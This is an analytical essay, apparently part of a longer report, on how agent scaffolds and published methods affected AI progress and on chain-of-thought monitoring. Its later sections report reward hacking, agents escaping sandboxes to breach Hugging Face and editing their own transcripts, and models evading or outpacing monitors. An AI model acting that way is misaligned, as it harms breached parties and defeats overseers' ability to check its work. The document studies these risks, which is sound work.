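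Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard's data and found that switching scaffolds could, in the best cases, give the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that progress in algorithms cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so the best switches reduced the price by as much as roughly two years of that progress would.

They also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy than models did, after adjusting for price and benchmark. This method favours scaffolds because most of them ran on only one benchmark, so the analysis could fit scaffold effects separately for each benchmark, while it gave each model a single effect across all benchmarks. Adjusting for price also removes some of the difference between strong and weak models.

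### Several models in one scaffold

Holding the scaffold fixed shows how much the choice of model matters. The first two rows below come from Lin and colleagues, and the next two come from the CORE-Bench results above. The last row comes from the runs without added instructions in Chen and colleagues' study of test writing.

| Test | Scaffold | Models | Scores | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Shell only | GPT-5.4 and three cheaper models | 36.5% to 69.7% | 33 points |
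| Terminal-Bench 2 | Automatically improved scaffold | The same four | 41.6% to 77.0% | 35 points |
| CORE-Bench Hard | CORE-Agent | Four Claude models | 33% to 51% | 18 points |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Code | The same four | 42% to 78% | 36 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-swe-agent | Four models from four companies | 60.0% to 74.2% | 14 points |

The spreads between models are about as large as those between scaffolds, but both depend on which models and scaffolds the tables include. Adding a model from 2022 would widen the ranges in the second table, as a badly designed scaffold would in the first.

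Over several years, better models have clearly mattered more than better scaffolds. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon of leading models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or grown nearly sevenfold a year. METR took most of its measurements with two fairly general scaffolds, so better scaffolds can't explain most of that growth.

Even when every model runs in the same scaffold, the choice of scaffold affects how they compare. Opus 4.1 looks better than its successor, Opus 4.5, with CORE-Agent but much worse with Claude Code. The Center for AI Safety runs every model in a scaffold called Terminus-2, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. This is a reasonable way to treat companies equally, but on Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.4 solved fewer tasks with Terminus-2 (62.9%) than with a single shell tool (69.7%).

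### How far 100 lines of code can go

In July 2025, mini-swe-agent scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified with about 100 lines of Python, according to SWE-bench. The benchmark's maintainers now use it to compare models and say they don't tune it for higher scores. It compares well with far larger agents, but Barbaste and colleagues note that this comparison uses scores that developers reported themselves, with different models and at different times.

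The benchmark may also hide differences between scaffolds, because a model that has memorized a fix needs little help from its scaffold to reproduce it. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that the models OpenAI checked had been trained on at least some of the problems and solutions.

Terminal-Bench 2 gives better evidence, because Lin and colleagues ran every agent on GPT-5.4. Their shell-only agent, which is similar to mini-swe-agent, scored 69.7%. It beat OpenCode (47.2%) and Terminus-2 and came within about two tasks of Codex (71.9%). The gap with Codex means little, because Anthropic found that scores on this benchmark change with the computing resources available to each task, even when the model and scaffold stay the same.

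### Improving a scaffold automatically

Lin and colleagues then used GPT-5.4 to improve the shell-only agent. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes two related systems, AutoHarness and Meta-Harness. Lin's system repeats this cycle:

1. The coding agent attempts all 89 tasks at least twice.
2. A second agent reads the transcripts and writes a report on why each task succeeded or failed.
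3. A third agent edits the scaffold's files. For every edit, it predicts which tasks will start to pass and which may start to fail.
4. After the next round of attempts, the software compares the predictions with the results and reverses edits that didn't work.

The third agent can't change the model, its reasoning budget or the program that checks the answers, which rules out the easiest ways to cheat. At the start, another agent reads public material on coding agents and turns some of it into skills, so published designs can influence a scaffold even when no person reads them.

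Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the score from 69.7% to 77.0%. To find out which parts of the final scaffold had helped, the team added each one separately to the original agent.

| Scaffold | What it adds | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Shell only | | 69.7% |
| With memory | 12 lessons from earlier runs | 75.3% |
| With new tools | A shell that also shows hints from nearby files | 73.0% |
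| With middleware | Code that forces a final check before the agent stops | 71.9% |
| With the new system prompt | 79 lines of general working rules | 67.4% |
| With all four | | 77.0% |

The system prompt alone didn't help. It lowered the score by 2.3 points, but that is only about two tasks, too few to show that it did harm. The gains from the three useful parts, each tested alone, add up to 11.1 points, but the whole scaffold gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues think this is because several parts prompted the agent to recheck the same work. The result fits the diminishing returns that Davidson and colleagues expected.

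The third agent was much better at predicting what its edits would fix than what they would break. About a third of the fixes it predicted occurred, roughly five times the rate for random guesses. Only 12% of the failures it predicted occurred, about twice the random rate.

The 77.0% score is probably inflated, because the system improved the scaffold on the same 89 tasks that measured the result, and the memory contains lessons from those tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which the system hadn't used to improve the scaffold, the improved scaffold solved 75.6% of tasks and the shell-only agent solved 75.2%, a difference of two tasks in 500. The improved scaffold did use 12% fewer tokens.

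### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

A particular method usually helps less once models have learned to do the same thing, as happened with prompts to think step by step. Agent teams also stopped helping on average once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. But this doesn't mean that scaffolds in general matter less for stronger models.

Starace predicted before the experiment that they would, but the results didn't support this. On GAIA's easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, and only 4 to 13 points for the three strongest. On the harder questions, the gap was 20 points for Haiku and 14 for Opus 4.7, but Opus's gap rose to 28 when Starace excluded runs affected by the software fault.

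The scaffolds that did well with Opus had a separate planning step, which suggests that planning methods help. Some of the gap may come from the tools, though, because the ReAct agent had a web browser and the other two had a search tool. Starace also turned off the models' built-in reasoning, so a planning step had more to contribute than it would in most current products.

The improved scaffold from Lin and colleagues also had mixed results. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 10.1 points, Qwen 3.6 Plus by 6.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the four models tested, by 5.1. The much stronger GPT-5.4 gained 7.3 points at the reasoning setting used to develop the scaffold but only 2.3 at a lower or higher one. All these tests used the original 89 tasks, so they show that the scaffold works with other models but don't show whether it works on new problems.

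On SWE-bench Verified, the gains seem to have shrunk. Starace cites an earlier study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored 33% with a basic setup and 62.2% with a better one. For GPT-5.4, the automatically improved scaffold added less than half a percentage point. But strong models had already solved most of that benchmark, and harder tasks might have left more room for improvement.

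The most likely explanation for these results is that a scaffold helps most on tasks that a model can almost do. As models improve, those tasks change, and the scaffold that helps may change too. A scaffold can also supply what a better model still lacks, such as private project files, test results or specialised knowledge. For example, human-curated skills still helped every combination of model and agent in SkillsBench. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to remain important or become more so, but this is their personal view, not a result of their analysis.

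### Why the gain from a method is an upper bound

Even a perfect measurement of a method's benefit would overstate the effect of publishing it. Suppose an agent scores $A$ with a method and $B$ without it, and would have scored $N$ at the same date if nobody had published the paper. Publication then added $A - N$. The developers could always have used the plain version, so $N$ is at least $B$, and

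$$A - N \leq A - B.$$

If a method raises an agent from 70% to 77%, but the agent's developers would otherwise have found another technique that reached 75%, publication added two points rather than seven. Others had already found chain-of-thought prompting or something close to it, so the paper by Wei and colleagues doesn't account for the whole ninefold gain.

This limit applies only to the method's direct effect on that agent. A paper can also give other researchers ideas for better methods, whose benefits would have to be counted separately.

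## Would the products have come as soon without the papers?

Most of the products would probably have arrived within a few months of when they did. Publication could have mattered most for chain-of-thought, but a company was already selling a product that used the basic technique a year before the best-known paper. There is a better case that the research literature as a whole sped up the products, because it gave companies benchmarks, training recipes and staff that no single paper could.

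### From paper to product

The table pairs well-known papers from each family with the earliest commercial use that has a clear date. Earlier uses may exist, so the real delays could be shorter.

| Family | Paper | Commercial use | Delay | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (prompted) | Chain-of-thought, January 2022 | AI Dungeon's scoring bots, December 2020 | −13 months | None possible |
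| Reasoning (trained) | Chain-of-thought, January 2022 | o1, September 2024 | 32 months | Probable influence |
| Tools | WebGPT, December 2021 | ChatGPT's browsing plugin, March 2023 | 15 months | Explicit credit |
| Agent loop | ReAct, October 2022 | ChatGPT plugins, March 2023 | 5 months | Same mechanism only |
| Self-correction | Reflexion, March 2023 | OpenAI's Codex cloud agent, May 2025 | 26 months | Loose resemblance |
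| Search | Tree of Thoughts, May 2023 | Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | 24 months | Loose resemblance |
| Skills | Voyager, May 2023 | Agent Skills, October 2025 | 29 months | Loose resemblance |
| Agent teams | CAMEL, March 2023 | Anthropic's Research feature, by June 2025 | 27 months | Same mechanism only |
| Agent teams | AutoGen, August 2023 | Microsoft's Agent Framework, October 2025 | 26 months | Explicit credit |

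The launch of a product soon after a paper is weak evidence that the paper led to it. Meta's researchers published Toolformer in February 2023, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT plugins the following month. OpenAI is very unlikely to have designed, trained and tested plugins in those few weeks. It had been training models to use a browser since 2021, which also explains why plugins came so soon after ReAct. A paper and a product can also appear close together because both depended on the same advance, such as a better model.

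A long delay doesn't rule out influence either. Microsoft openly built its framework on AutoGen, but released it 26 months after the paper. The three products that only loosely resemble a paper came out 24 to 29 months after the paper each resembles, so the delays alone don't show which teams borrowed.

### Chain-of-thought before the paper

OpenAI gave a limited group of outsiders access to GPT-3 in mid-2020. Players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, could also use it through a setting called Dragon. The writer Gwern dates the discovery of step-by-step prompting to July 2020 in *NN Inner Monologue*. GPT-3 got most simple multiplication problems wrong when it had to answer immediately, but users found that it could often succeed if they wrote a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem.

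Zachary Robertson's post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* is one of the surviving records of such experiments. Robertson got GPT-3 to split the job of adding up a list into steps, then used one session to pick out the next number and another to keep the running total. The method was slow and made mistakes with larger sums. A reader who tried similar prompts got less impressive results.

Latitude, the company behind AI Dungeon, put the idea into its game. Its 2021 post *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities* describes how one of its researchers worked on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI had found that GPT-3 did no better than chance on this test, but the researcher raised its score above chance by having the model rephrase the input before answering. Latitude's general recipe was to add a line labelled "reason" between the input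 and output of each example in the prompt. Wei and colleagues did essentially the same thing a year later. Latitude had also noticed that larger models could handle more steps.

In December 2020, Latitude used this format for bots that scored players' moves. SantaBot, for instance, wrote a short analysis of whether a move spread Christmas spirit, then gave the move points. Players liked the commentary but learned to trick the bots into awarding 100,000 points, so Latitude capped the score.

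By February 2021 the technique had appeared in a paper, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021), which described prompts that make a model break a problem into parts before it gives a verdict. Reynolds and McDonell credited Robertson and an AI Dungeon user called KaryoKleptid, and noted that people had mostly shared such techniques on blogs and social media.

Paul Christiano, who led a research team at OpenAI until early 2021, wrote in 2023 that chain-of-thought had appeared several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release. Records from 2020 support this. He also recalled that people at OpenAI had discussed the idea before the company trained GPT-3. That would be the clearest case of independent invention, but no public document confirms it, and Christiano was arguing at the time that sharing information about agents did little harm.

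Not all of these discoveries were separate. Reynolds and McDonell built on Robertson's work, and Latitude's researcher could have picked up the trick from the company's own players. The players found a prompt, not a way to train reasoning models, and Wei and colleagues credit Ling and colleagues with using written-out steps to solve math problems as early as 2017. The title of Reisner's 2026 article in The Atlantic, "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning", which Gwern lists in *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, therefore overstates the players' role.

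Other agent methods also have early precedents. Gwern's *GPT-3* describes how Sharif Shameem got the model to "control" a web browser by dividing up the task, and how Andreas Stuhlmüller used it to break down forecasting questions. Gwern also suggests asking GPT-3 to double-check an earlier answer. These were demonstrations rather than working agents, but they show that people thought of such uses almost as soon as they had a capable model.

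The step-by-step trick then spread little for about 18 months. Christiano attributed this to limited access to GPT-3 and to the trick not yet working very well. It probably also mattered that nobody had properly measured how well it worked. Latitude's blog post about SantaBot gives no accuracy figures, and Wei and colleagues' benchmark results would have been much more useful to a company deciding whether to build on the idea.

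Models might have learned to reason in steps through training, even without any papers on prompting. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that models rewarded for correct answers "spontaneously develop" strategies that look like reasoning (quoted in Willison, 2025). But R1-Zero isn't confirmation that this happens without prompting, since its template already asked for reasoning.

### How ideas spread without papers

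OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 without publishing its training method. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months later, in late January 2025 (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, 2025). Companies can evidently catch up quickly with a competitor's method even when it is unpublished.

o1's release told them a good deal anyway. OpenAI had confirmed the general type of training, and anyone could try the model and see that the approach worked. That alone gave rivals a reason to invest. In December 2024, the AI researcher Irpan (2024), in *Late o1 Thoughts*, wrote that anyone who believed in scaling but hadn't looked into the approach since o1's release wasn't a serious person.

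Four months is probably less time than DeepSeek needed in total. It had published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 in its *DeepSeekMath* paper in February 2024, seven months before o1. Another explanation for DeepSeek's speed is distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, reports that the White House AI adviser David Sacks said DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, and OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, which would have made the full reasoning harder to copy. Under either explanation, DeepSeek didn't need a paper about o1 to build R1.

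Features of coding agents now spread even faster. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of eight agents from April and July 2026 and concluded that "convergence became imitation". Codex adopted Claude Code's hook names and added a tool that imports a user's Claude Code sessions and settings. OpenHands can read Claude Code's plugins, and OpenCode looks for skills in Claude Code's folders. Hermes's developers credit four rivals in their code comments, including Codex for its approvals and Goose for its context hints.

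Over the same three months, the number of provider-native agents with a read-only plan mode rose from two of the four to all four. The number of agents that could restore files to an earlier point in a session rose from one to three.

This copying is a poor guide to how ideas spread in 2022, when there were hardly any agent products to copy. It's also easier to copy a plan mode than to train a reasoning model. Some of the copying is only for compatibility, since a company that wants to win over Claude Code's users has good reason to support their existing files. But once a few successful products exist, an idea can reach the rest of the industry without anyone publishing a paper about it.

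Planning methods may also have spread through company guides. Barbaste and colleagues leave open whether Anthropic's design articles influenced other companies' agents, described what everyone had already learned, or both. Anthropic based the first article partly on its work with dozens of teams building agents, which suggests that at least some of the advice was already common practice.

Coding agents mostly use subagents to explore a codebase rather than to write code in parallel. This pattern is just as ambiguous, because it fits Anthropic's advice but teams could also have learned it by watching their agents make conflicting edits.

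### The case that papers sped things up

All of this evidence is consistent with the papers having mattered a great deal. People found step-by-step prompting in 2020, but little came of it for 18 months. Then Wei and colleagues gave it a memorable name, chain-of-thought, and measured its effect on standard benchmarks. Within nine months, researchers had published four methods that built on it: self-consistency, STaR, "Let's think step by step" and ReAct. If Google had kept the result secret, its own staff would have had to come up with all four.

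Shared benchmarks helped too. When researchers report results on GSM8K or SWE-bench, a company can see which ideas work without repeating every experiment. Companies that train agents also need tasks with automatic tests, and SWE-bench showed how to make such tasks from ordinary bug reports.

Published training recipes save even more work. The AI researcher Huan Sun told Scientific American (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, 2025) that almost all reinforcement learning on language models up to that point in 2025 might have been inspired by R1 in some way. DeepSeek also described what had failed, including its attempt at Monte Carlo tree search, which could save a rival months of similar experiments.

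Public results also make spending easier to justify, because a research manager can defend an expensive training run by pointing to another group that has succeeded with a similar one. Companies can also hire graduates who learned the methods from open papers and code, and there are far more of these graduates than the few authors who changed jobs.

These are good reasons to think that open research as a whole made agents arrive sooner, but they are weaker reasons to think that any single paper did. If Wei and colleagues had published nothing, other groups could have made up for much of the loss, since Nye and colleagues had put worked steps in a prompt a few weeks earlier. There would have been no other groups to learn from if no one had published anything. The R1 report is also a less clear example than it looks, because many companies would have worked on reasoning models after o1 anyway.

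### Was the model the bottleneck?

Auto-GPT is a useful test of whether a lack of ideas was the main thing holding agents back. In the spring of 2023, anyone with access to GPT-4 could download it and run an agent loop. Public interest was enormous, so agents didn't lack attention, but Auto-GPT was not reliable enough for most real work. Christiano noted that year that programs like it had caught on before they worked in practice, and that people had developed them several times independently.

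Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code in February 2025, almost two years later, using much the same basic loop. Models had improved greatly in the meantime. At the rate METR estimated, the time horizon of leading models would have doubled about five times. METR also found no clear difference when it compared Claude Code with a simple ReAct loop. Together, this evidence suggests that useful agents became possible mainly because models improved.

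But Auto-GPT's scaffold was also part of the problem. In the Minecraft experiments, Voyager made its first tools far faster than Auto-GPT, even without its skill library, though both used GPT-4. A better scaffold could therefore greatly improve the same model's results, at least in a game with clear feedback.

The papers also contributed to better models, because companies trained them to reason in steps and use tools partly with published methods. Auto-GPT's failure is good evidence that publishing ReAct six months later would have barely changed when useful agents arrived. It's much weaker evidence that delaying chain-of-thought would have mattered as little, because chain-of-thought became part of how companies trained the models.

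### A rough estimate

A simple formula makes the remaining disagreement easier to see:

$$G = D \times s$$

Here $G$ is the number of months gained by publishing, $D$ is the number of months until the idea would have spread anyway, and $s$ is the share of progress that depended on the idea. If an idea would otherwise have spread ten months later, and a fifth of the progress toward a product depended on it, then publishing it brought the product forward by two months, because the other four-fifths of the work could have continued in the meantime.

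The inputs in the next table are illustrations, not measurements.

| Case | $D$ | $s$ | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought, low | 2 months | 10% | 0.2 (about 6 days) |
| Chain-of-thought, high | 12 months | 50% | 6 |
| Tree of Thoughts, low | 1 month | 0% | 0 |
| Tree of Thoughts, high | 6 months | 5% | 0.3 (about 9 days) |

In the low case for chain-of-thought, the scratchpad paper or the GPT-3 users' discovery would soon have caught on anyway, and most progress toward agents came from larger models and ordinary engineering. In the high case, the idea would have stayed obscure for another year, as it had for the previous 18 months, and half of the progress toward agents depended on it.

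The low case for Tree of Thoughts reflects how few products use tree search. RAP appeared in the same month, so a similar idea would have been available almost as soon without Tree of Thoughts. The high case allows for some hidden influence, for instance if companies used tree search to produce training data.

For chain-of-thought, the low case is probably closer to the truth. Nye and colleagues' paper makes a year's delay hard to believe, and if useful agents had to wait for better models anyway, some of the delay could have passed during that wait. But reasoning models now matter so much that a share ($s$) of 10% may be too low. With a delay of four months and a share of 25%, the gain would be one month.

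The formula treats both inputs as known, but $s$ in particular is little more than a guess. It also ignores Christiano's argument that faster progress at one time means slower progress later. And the gains from several papers can't simply be added, because a delay to chain-of-thought would also have delayed the methods that built on it.

The literature as a whole could have mattered much more than any of these cases suggests, because if nothing had been published, no other group's paper could have made up for the loss. If companies had needed 18 extra months to develop the same methods in secret, and half of their progress depended on those methods, open publication would have brought agents forward by nine months. Both of those inputs are as speculative as the earlier ones.

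## What does the record mean for researchers who fear speeding up agents?

Some safety researchers hold back work on agents because it could help companies build more capable ones before anyone knows how to control them. In July 2023 Christiano argued for more openness, especially about what existing agents can and can't do. He wrote at the request of ARC Evals (now METR), a group that tested models for dangerous abilities. Events since then have supported his argument for publishing test results more than his argument that agents would be an unusually safe kind of AI.

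### Christiano's argument

Christiano's first point was that an agent like Auto-GPT works toward a goal through steps that people can read and would find reasonable, so they can intervene. A large model trained only on final results might reach the same goal through reasoning that nobody can follow, and it might learn to behave well only while its developers are watching. He therefore preferred a smaller model in a good scaffold to a larger model that does equally well on its own. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini also argued in 2023 that language-model agents were a relatively safe route to advanced AI.

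The second point was that improving agents earlier slows later progress, because it uses up easy improvements that would otherwise accumulate. If companies spend billions on models and only millions on agents, they leave a backlog of these improvements, which Christiano called an "overhang". Once agents become profitable, companies will find the improvements quickly, and abilities will jump.

He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, and considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. He also thought a later day would be worth more, because researchers could study more dangerous systems directly and governments would take the problem more seriously. If each day of acceleration gives back $c$ days, and a later day is worth $v$ times as much as a day now, the net value is

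$$cv - 1.$$

Christiano guessed that $v$ was about 2 for technical research. At $v = 2$, the result is zero if $c = 0.5$, a gain of 0.8 days if $c = 0.9$, and a loss of one day if $c = 0$. He expected $v$ to be higher for policy work, which would make the trade look better.

Christiano was ambivalent about better agents and only tentatively thought their overall effect was good. He strongly discouraged people from speeding up agents to improve safety, partly because commercial researchers were already looking for the same improvements. He was much more confident that it was good to share what agents can do. His "wild guess" was that sharing information about AI capabilities did 5 to 10 times as much good as any resulting acceleration did harm, because the information mostly reaches people outside the field.

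### The case for holding back

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika argued in 2022 that safety researchers should try to improve safety relative to general capabilities, and avoid work that mainly advances both. By that standard, building a better agent scaffold is a poor safety project, even if the researcher hopes to study how agents fail.

Publication is also hard to reverse, whereas a group that keeps a method private can still release it later. Investors may respond to a promising result long before anyone knows whether it is safe to build on. Christiano accepted that sharing would attract some extra investment and disagreed mainly about how much that mattered.

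The most serious problem for Christiano's argument is that a readable method may not stay readable. Researchers can publish a scaffold that makes an agent explain each step, and a company can then train a model on the successful runs. The company gets the ability without having to keep the scaffold that made the agent easy to inspect. One person who replied to Christiano predicted that once agents could compete economically, companies would optimise them further and eliminate the safety benefits.

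In another reply, someone asked what would happen if an evaluation accidentally led to a large improvement. Most papers on agents have had little visible effect on products, but a policy that is usually harmless can still be bad if a rare paper does most of the damage. Chain-of-thought prompting began as eight worked examples, and in January 2022 it would have been hard to predict how much companies would later build on it.

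Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made the objection that is easiest to test. He expected the fastest route to capable agents to be end-to-end training, in which a model practises whole tasks in complicated environments and developers reward the outcome. He considered this among the least safe ways for AI to develop, because the resulting agents would be hard to audit. He still thought that sharing information about what models can do was good on balance.

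Withholding research has drawbacks too. Another commenter pointed out that programs like Auto-GPT had surprised many people who worked on alignment, and that if safety researchers kept their work secret, they could end up less informed than the people building the agents.

### Did agents stay readable?

The exchange between Christiano and Habryka contains several predictions specific enough to check.

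| Prediction from 2023 | Who made it | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers would do more end-to-end training of agents. | Habryka | Correct |
| End-to-end training would make only a marginal difference to performance. | Christiano | Wrong |
| Models trained this way would still reason in steps that look understandable and use human tools. | Christiano | Mostly correct, but weakening |
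| Models would do more of their reasoning internally, and chains of thought would become less faithful. | Habryka | Increasingly supported |
| Splitting tasks among separate contexts would help about as much as chain-of-thought. | Christiano (50% likely) | True for some research tasks, not in general |

DeepSeek's results with R1-Zero settle the second prediction. The two men disagreed less about the fourth prediction than it seems. Christiano also expected written reasoning to become less faithful on questions of any fixed difficulty, because models would learn to answer them immediately. He thought models would still need written reasoning for harder questions.

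Christiano's timing was unlucky, because he was describing agents built from prompts at about the time OpenAI, his former employer, found a way to train reasoning into models. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company got its first convincing results on scaling up the training of reasoning models in mid-2023.

Christiano had also suggested that agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how developers score its work. That was plausible for an agent that only imitates sensible human steps, but not once companies rewarded agents for passing tests, because an agent can sometimes pass a test without doing the job.

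Much of an agent's work is still easy to read, because tool calls, skills and the tasks an orchestrator gives its subagents are mostly ordinary text or code. But the planning has largely moved into the model, and outsiders see less of it than they did with a ReAct prompt. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), as of May 2026 OpenAI gave developers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models left the reasoning out by default. So agents are still partly the readable compositions Christiano described, but Habryka was right about where most of the new ability would come from.

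### Was there a backlog of unused improvements?

In 2023, Voyager outperformed Auto-GPT when both used the same model, which shows that the scaffold alone could improve an agent's performance. One commenter cited Voyager to challenge Habryka's doubts about elaborate scaffolds.

METR's test of Claude Code and the scores of mini-swe-agent suggest that the backlog in scaffolds was much smaller by 2026, at least for coding. This may not hold more generally, because there was a large gap between scaffolds on CORE-Bench.

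This pattern fits Christiano's account, in which early investment uses up the easy improvements. It fits equally well with the simpler explanation that better models no longer needed scaffolds. We can't tell how much of the backlog the early work removed, because we can't observe what would have happened if nobody had worked on scaffolds in 2023.

The largest backlog of neglected improvements was probably in training. DeepSeek got R1-Zero's gains without a bigger base model, so the base model must have had a lot of unused potential. That supports Christiano's general claim that neglected improvements can arrive suddenly, but not the idea that publishing better scaffolds would have prevented the jump. Published scaffolds may even have shown companies which behaviour to train for.

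The value of $c$ therefore remains a guess. According to one reply, developers also learn how to build agents through early investment, so they can put better models to use faster when they arrive. If that effect were large enough, $c$ would be negative, and a day gained now would bring later dangers forward by more than a day.

### Reasoning that a monitor can read

The clearest safety benefit of step-by-step reasoning is that another program can read it. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to read the reasoning of a stronger OpenAI model as it worked on coding tasks (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). GPT-4o detected reward hacking far better when it read the reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs. The weaker model's success as a monitor matters because developers may not have a trustworthy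 model as capable as the one they are watching.

That July, researchers from several rival companies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), METR and other organisations jointly recommended more work on such monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They called the method promising but imperfect, warned that it could easily stop working, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, presented at a 2026 conference, again found that monitors did better when they could see the reasoning than when they saw only actions, and that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor.

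An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how useful the method could be. OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The system wasn't running on those agents. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since examined its agents' reasoning much more closely.

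OpenAI's claim is about what would have happened, and the company has an interest in showing that its new safeguards work. The agents had also looked for ways to edit or delete their transcripts. According to Henry, METR found that the agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though all the changes were small. A written record can be very useful but still not reliable enough to be the only safeguard.

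Several findings from late 2026 suggest that the benefit is shrinking. AISI's report on its tests of new models, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. One test measured how hard a math problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had got past about six minutes.

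If a model can work without written steps, a monitor can no longer assume that the model had to write down a moderately complicated plan to make one. This ability doesn't mean that the model hides its reasoning in practice.

OpenAI's own view became less optimistic during the year. In March, its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented it as reassuring that models were bad at following instructions about what to write in their reasoning. In November, its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can improve this control, and that models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning. It concluded that monitoring will become harder as models become more intelligent. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity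 is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with text prediction.

If better text prediction makes reasoning harder to monitor, keeping agent scaffolds secret would do little to protect monitoring. Training decisions matter more. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded several models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, which could teach a model to write what the grader rewards. OpenAI found no clear sign that this made the models' reasoning harder to monitor, but it expects that enough such grading would.

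The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This training improved monitoring in three test models whose reasoning had become less informative, including one that had learned to evade a monitor. The method has not yet been shown to work on the strongest commercial models.

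The 2022 papers deserve only part of the credit for this benefit. Companies might well have built models that reason in text without them, because users had found step-by-step prompting independently and written reasoning lets a model work longer on hard problems. If that history reduces the papers' share of the blame for acceleration, it also reduces their share of the credit for monitoring.

### What ARC Evals published

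ARC Evals took a middle course. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues tested four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude. The 12 tasks ranged from finding a password in a computer's files to carrying out a phishing attack on a volunteer. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing task, one agent took more than a hundred actions but researched someone else with the same name as the target.

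ARC Evals published how many agents completed each task but did not release the agents' code. A commenter on Christiano's post worried that companies might compete for the best score on such dangerous tasks. The reply was that publishing only these counts, and not each agent's results, already made models harder to compare. Christiano thought ARC Evals should eventually share considerably more, including transcripts and detailed accounts of what agents did well and badly.

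The restraint probably did little to hold back rival developers. The January 2024 version of the report explains the agents' loop, their command-line tool and how they shortened long histories. Three of the four agents could also hand tasks to subagents that started with a fresh context, much as many coding agents do now. A competent engineer could have rebuilt these designs from the description, and Kinniment and colleagues noted that others had already explored similar ones extensively.

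They also warned that their results didn't set an upper limit on what the same models could do, because better scaffolds or fine-tuning could produce more capable agents. The warning was useful to people outside the field, and publishing it didn't require explaining how to build such agents.

METR became more open after 2023, when it withheld details of weak agents it had built itself. In 2024 it released Vivaria, its software for running agent evaluations, and RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with transcripts of agents attempting them. By 2026 it was publishing comparisons of named products. After the Hugging Face breach, in which agents much stronger than METR's earlier ones did real damage, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how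 those agents acted and reasoned.

### Which publications seem to matter most?

| What researchers publish | Likely effect on how soon agents improve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A new arrangement of model calls, such as tree search | Usually small | Few products use these designs, and simple loops compete well. |
| A training recipe | Large | DeepSeek's report gave other developers a tested procedure and a list of failures. |
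| Tasks with automatic scoring | Potentially large | Companies can use the same kind of task to train agents. |
| Results of evaluations | Probably small | Results show what an agent can do, but not how to build a better one. |
| Methods for monitoring agents | Probably small | They help developers find bad behaviour, though training against a monitor can teach a model to evade it. |

The third row is awkward for Christiano, who wanted people to share tasks and evaluation frameworks, among other things. Moonshot, for example, trained Kimi K2 on tasks much like SWE-bench's. A researcher can reduce this risk by publishing the scores and a few sample tasks and keeping the rest private. That also keeps the answers out of future training data, so the test stays useful for longer, but other researchers can't fully check the results.

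Monitoring tests involve the same choice. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of OpenAI's datasets for measuring how well a monitor can read a model's reasoning (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). This lets other companies and outside researchers make the same measurements, but a careless developer could also train on the datasets and get a model that looks more monitorable than it is.

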